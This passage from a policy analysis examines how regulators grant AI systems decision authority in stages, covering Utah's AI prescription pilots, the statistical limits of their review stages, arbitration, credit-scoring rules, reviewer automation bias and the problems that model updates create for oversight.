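A deadline in the bill could undo much of this. If the state hasn't decided on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 when it needs an ethics review, the applicant can get a provisional license automatically just by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The license lasts up to 90 days, so a system could treat patients for three months before any official examines its test results. The Cicero Institute defends the deadline as a way to stop regulators from blocking applications by ignoring them, and argues that long waits for care already harm patients. That harm is real, but an automatic refusal with a right to appeal would also force officials to act, without admitting unchecked systems.

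### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah already lets AI systems prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule also agrees. The agreement gives the company no license or property right, and the office may end it at any time for any reason, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

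The first company was Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes the program as the first in the country to authorize autonomous AI renewals. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The system asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The original list had nearly 200 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control, but no controlled substances.

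Doctronic's application included a test score. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reproduces the company's account of a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its first diagnosis agreed in 81%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* identifies Matt Pavelle as Doctronic's co-founder, and he appears to have co-written the study. The study also covered urgent care, which is a different job from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years. However much weight Utah gave the 99.2% figure, it still required physicians to check the system's renewals.

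A second company, Legion Health, renews only psychiatric drugs. A third, Nolla Health, goes further, because its system diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the state added three pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. The three prescribing programs here have similar stages:

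| | Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | No figure in the review plan |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Sample each week | At least 95% |

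The patient numbers for Nolla come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The office's own account differs somewhat. The office requires two physicians to approve each early prescription independently, and describes the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10%. It also requires "zero missed hard stops". A hard stop is a rule that blocks the system from treating certain patients, such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

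A physician's name is on every prescription, and the physician remains legally responsible. But from the second stage on, the prescription can go to the pharmacy before a physician has looked at the case, so the system has decision authority in the sense used here. If the system fails badly, the company must return to full physician review.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability to its users for harm the system causes. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep checking the system, as the maker of IDx-DR has.

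### How much the stages can show

If Nolla's system makes no errors with its first 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its true error rate. After 500 patients without an error, the bound is about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would leave the patient with irritated skin or acne that doesn't clear up.

After 250 patients without an error, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.2% on Doctronic's error rate, which is high for a blood thinner. With nearly 200 drugs, 250 patients is also little more than one per drug, so the first stage might have included nobody who took the riskiest ones. Utah has since fixed part of this problem by advancing each group of drugs separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and by removing two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. If the groups matched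 the nine classes in Doctronic's drug list, physicians would review 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops is a separate minimum, so a high agreement rate can't make up for treating a pregnant patient by mistake. But the strength of the evidence that a system meets it depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If a hard stop applies to 5% of 300 patients, the system faces only 15 such cases. Even if it catches all 15, its long-run miss rate could still be up to about 18%. Testers could learn far more by writing several hundred cases with hidden hard stops.

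Each stage also ends in a cutoff, with the same measurement error as any other. A rate above 98% allows Legion at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and a rate above 99% allows at most nine in 1,000. If requests are independent, the chances of passing are roughly these:

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first stage | Passes the second stage | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
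| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A system whose decisions a physician would disagree with 2% of the time has nearly an even chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing both. The drawback of the second stage is that patients may already have their drugs when the physician reviews the decision. In 1,000 requests, a physician would disagree with about 20 of that system's decisions, though reviewers who noticed the pattern early could stop the pilot sooner.

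Random samples in the last stage are a much weaker check. Suppose a system handles 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check 100 of them, and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. If three or more errors in a sample trigger an investigation, the first month's sample has only a 58% chance of triggering one. The same rule would raise a false alarm in about 8% of months when nothing had changed. A larger sample would help, but it would take up some of the physicians' time the system is supposed to save.

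### The dispute with the medical board

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it before the agreement, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The warning raises a problem of construct validity. Doctronic's reviewers check whether renewing the drug is appropriate, given what the system has learned from the patient. A physician who examined the patient might find that a different drug would now be better. The system and the reviewer can therefore agree on every case while patients get worse care than they would at a visit. Utah limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, which shortens the time a better drug could be missed, but the agreement rate still doesn't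 measure how good the treatment is.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. When a physician and the system disagree, reviewers also use an established scoring procedure to assess how risky the disagreement is. This is better than an agreement rate alone because it separates trivial differences from dangerous ones. The board now has a working group that sees proposals before the state approves them.

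Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects to the design of the stages. In a letter to the Utah office that draws on recent medical scholarship, it warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" after an initial subset of cases. This is true, but the scheme is meant to reduce review, since a system that always needed a physician would save little of the physician's time. The objection is strongest for Doctronic's original plan, which named the rates the company had to measure but not how high they had to be, so the company could hardly fail a stage. The office now says that pilots ordinarily need a numeric agreement rate and that a pilot that misses it does not advance.

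### Arbitration and courts

The American Arbitration Association has been more cautious. In November 2025 it announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labeled examples. Both parties must opt in. The system first summarizes each side's submissions, and the parties check that it has understood them. It then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can revise and must authorize before it becomes an award.

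The association described this as a way to validate the system's accuracy, but its announcement gives no score or pass mark. An arbitrator has to authorize every award, so the system's role is advisory, and the parties consent to its use, which answers much of Estlund's question about who made the machine boss. Utah keeps the task fixed and gradually reduces supervision, while the association plans to keep the human arbitrator and add new industries, types of cases and larger claims. Each addition needs fresh evidence, because the system's performance on construction awards may reveal little about how it would handle an employment dispute, where much more can depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

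The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that help judges research facts and apply the law as high-risk. Its recital 61 states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding by themselves. No level of accuracy would change the recital's position. Like Estlund, the Act treats the right to decide as separate from competence. A court that uses such a system for advice would still need evidence of its accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum score for this use.

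### Credit scoring

Lenders have used statistical models for decades, and regulators have written specific rules for them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a credit scoring system to use applicants' ages as a predictive factor only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." To meet that definition, the developer must build the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable recent period, and validate it with accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it to keep it predictive.

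The rule sets no minimum score. A lender may buy a system but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails validation, it no longer meets the definition for that lender, even if it still works for other lenders. This rule would have helped the hospitals that bought the first Epic sepsis model based on the vendor's figures.

Regulation B also requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must name the factors that actually counted against the applicant, such as a short credit history, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

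Mortgage lending comes closer to formal admission. Under a 2019 rule from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test a proposed credit score model for accuracy, reliability and integrity. If the model does well, they conduct a separate business assessment that covers fair lending, competition and the effects on their own operations. The agency must also approve the result. In 2022 it approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The rule requires more than accuracy, even though repayment is one of the easiest outcomes to measure.

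European law focuses more on how lenders use a score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the number is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. European data protection law generally forbids such decisions when they significantly affect someone, unless a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents.

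The ruling means that a company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by calling its system advisory. But a court then has to find out how often loan officers depart from the score, and a bank could encourage a few token departures to make it look as if its officers make the decisions.

The AI Act adds duties for the developers of credit scoring systems, which it also treats as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, keep records, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. For most of these systems, the developer itself assesses whether the system meets these requirements. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

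### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A staged grant relies on human reviewers to correct the system's errors and to count them. Reviewers who accept whatever the system proposes will miss those errors, so they can neither correct nor count them. The AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment was small, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients. But even the very experienced radiologists made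 many errors that they would probably have avoided without the suggestions.

People don't always follow a system's recommendations. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky after it required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The judges often overrode the recommendation and gradually returned to their old habits. A low rate of agreement between reviewers and a system can thus reflect the reviewers' habits rather than the system's mistakes.

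Both effects distort the rate that decides whether a system advances. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that reviewers object to, and f the share of right decisions that they object to. Then

measured disagreement = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Suppose one system is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers catch 40% of the errors and never object to a correct decision. The reviewers disagree with 2% of its decisions, so its agreement rate is 98%. Another system is wrong only 1% of the time, but its reviewers catch 90% of the errors and also object to 4% of the correct decisions, so its agreement rate is about 95%. With a cutoff of 97%, only the first system would advance, even though it is wrong five times as often.

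A regulator can reduce this problem by having physicians decide each case before they see the system's answer. This takes more of their time, but only while the system is earning its authority. It can also plant errors among the cases to see how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, d is about 60%, and the rule of three becomes

error rate < 3 / (n × d)

With 500 cases in which reviewers found no error, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.6% to 1%. A second reviewer helps only if the two don't both start from the machine's suggestion. Nolla's pilot requires two independent physicians, but both could still tend to trust the machine.

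Some doctors object to human review of medical AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in *JAMA* in August 2026, predicts that AI alone will do better than physicians who use AI at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. It argues that once a system is consistently better than people, reviewers who try to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. The article also appears on the website of Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm. Emanuel is one of its authors, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them.

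Good evidence supports part of the *JAMA* argument. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments didn't measure what patients would accept, which is the subject of Whyte's question about chest pain.

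Emanuel also co-wrote the April proposal, which requires clinicians to review a system's early cases. The two positions are compatible. A hospital needs reviewers at first because it doesn't yet know whether the system is better than its own doctors, and an average over 106 experiments can't establish that. If the system proves clearly better, the hospital has a reason to stop letting reviewers overrule it in ordinary cases, but it would still need reviewers to measure the system's performance. When a reviewer disagrees with the system, for example, the hospital could send the case to a second physician who hasn't seen either answer, instead of automatically following the reviewer.

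### When the model changes

The evidence from each stage describes the version of the system that handled those cases. If the developer then replaces the underlying language model, the new version may be better on average but make mistakes that the old one didn't. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Current models are far better at mathematics, but a user in 2023 could have missed the change because the product's name stayed the same.

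Frequent updates can stop a regulator from collecting enough evidence about any one version of a model. Suppose a pilot handles 100 patients a month and the developer changes the model every two months. Each version is then tested on only 200 patients, so even if it makes no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1.5%. Pooling patients across versions would lower that bound, but it assumes that the versions make errors equally often, which is what the regulator needs to find out.

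The proposals only partly address this. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning benchmarks annually, which could be many months after an update. The Cicero bill requires yearly performance reports and lets the state suspend a license if performance declines. It also requires companies to keep a copy of every version of a system for two years so that auditors can replay its decisions. An earlier version of the bill, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, applied this requirement to the whole system, including the model's weights. The August version exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. Many medical products are built on such models, so auditors may be unable to replay the part most likely to have caused an error.

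Reusing old cases can greatly reduce the work of testing a new version. A company that has finished Doctronic's first two stages has 1,250 patients whose cases a physician has reviewed. It can run the new version on all of them and send physicians only the cases where the new version's answer differs from the old one's. If 2% differ, physicians have 25 cases to read. A large drop in quality would show up within hours, before the new version had treated anyone.

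A replay can't fully replace new patients, though. The stored conversations contain answers to the old version's questions. If the new version fails to ask about pregnancy, a record that already includes the answer will hide the mistake. Developers may also tune new versions to the stored cases, so the regulator should keep some of them secret and regularly add recent ones. If the new version does well in the replay, it could start with a small share of patients under full review and advance faster than the original did.

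The regulator could also require the company to keep one version for the whole pilot, as the researchers did in the IDx-DR trial. Every case would then count toward the same system. But AI improves quickly, and by the end of a year-long pilot, patients might be getting care from a clearly worse model than the company could have offered them.
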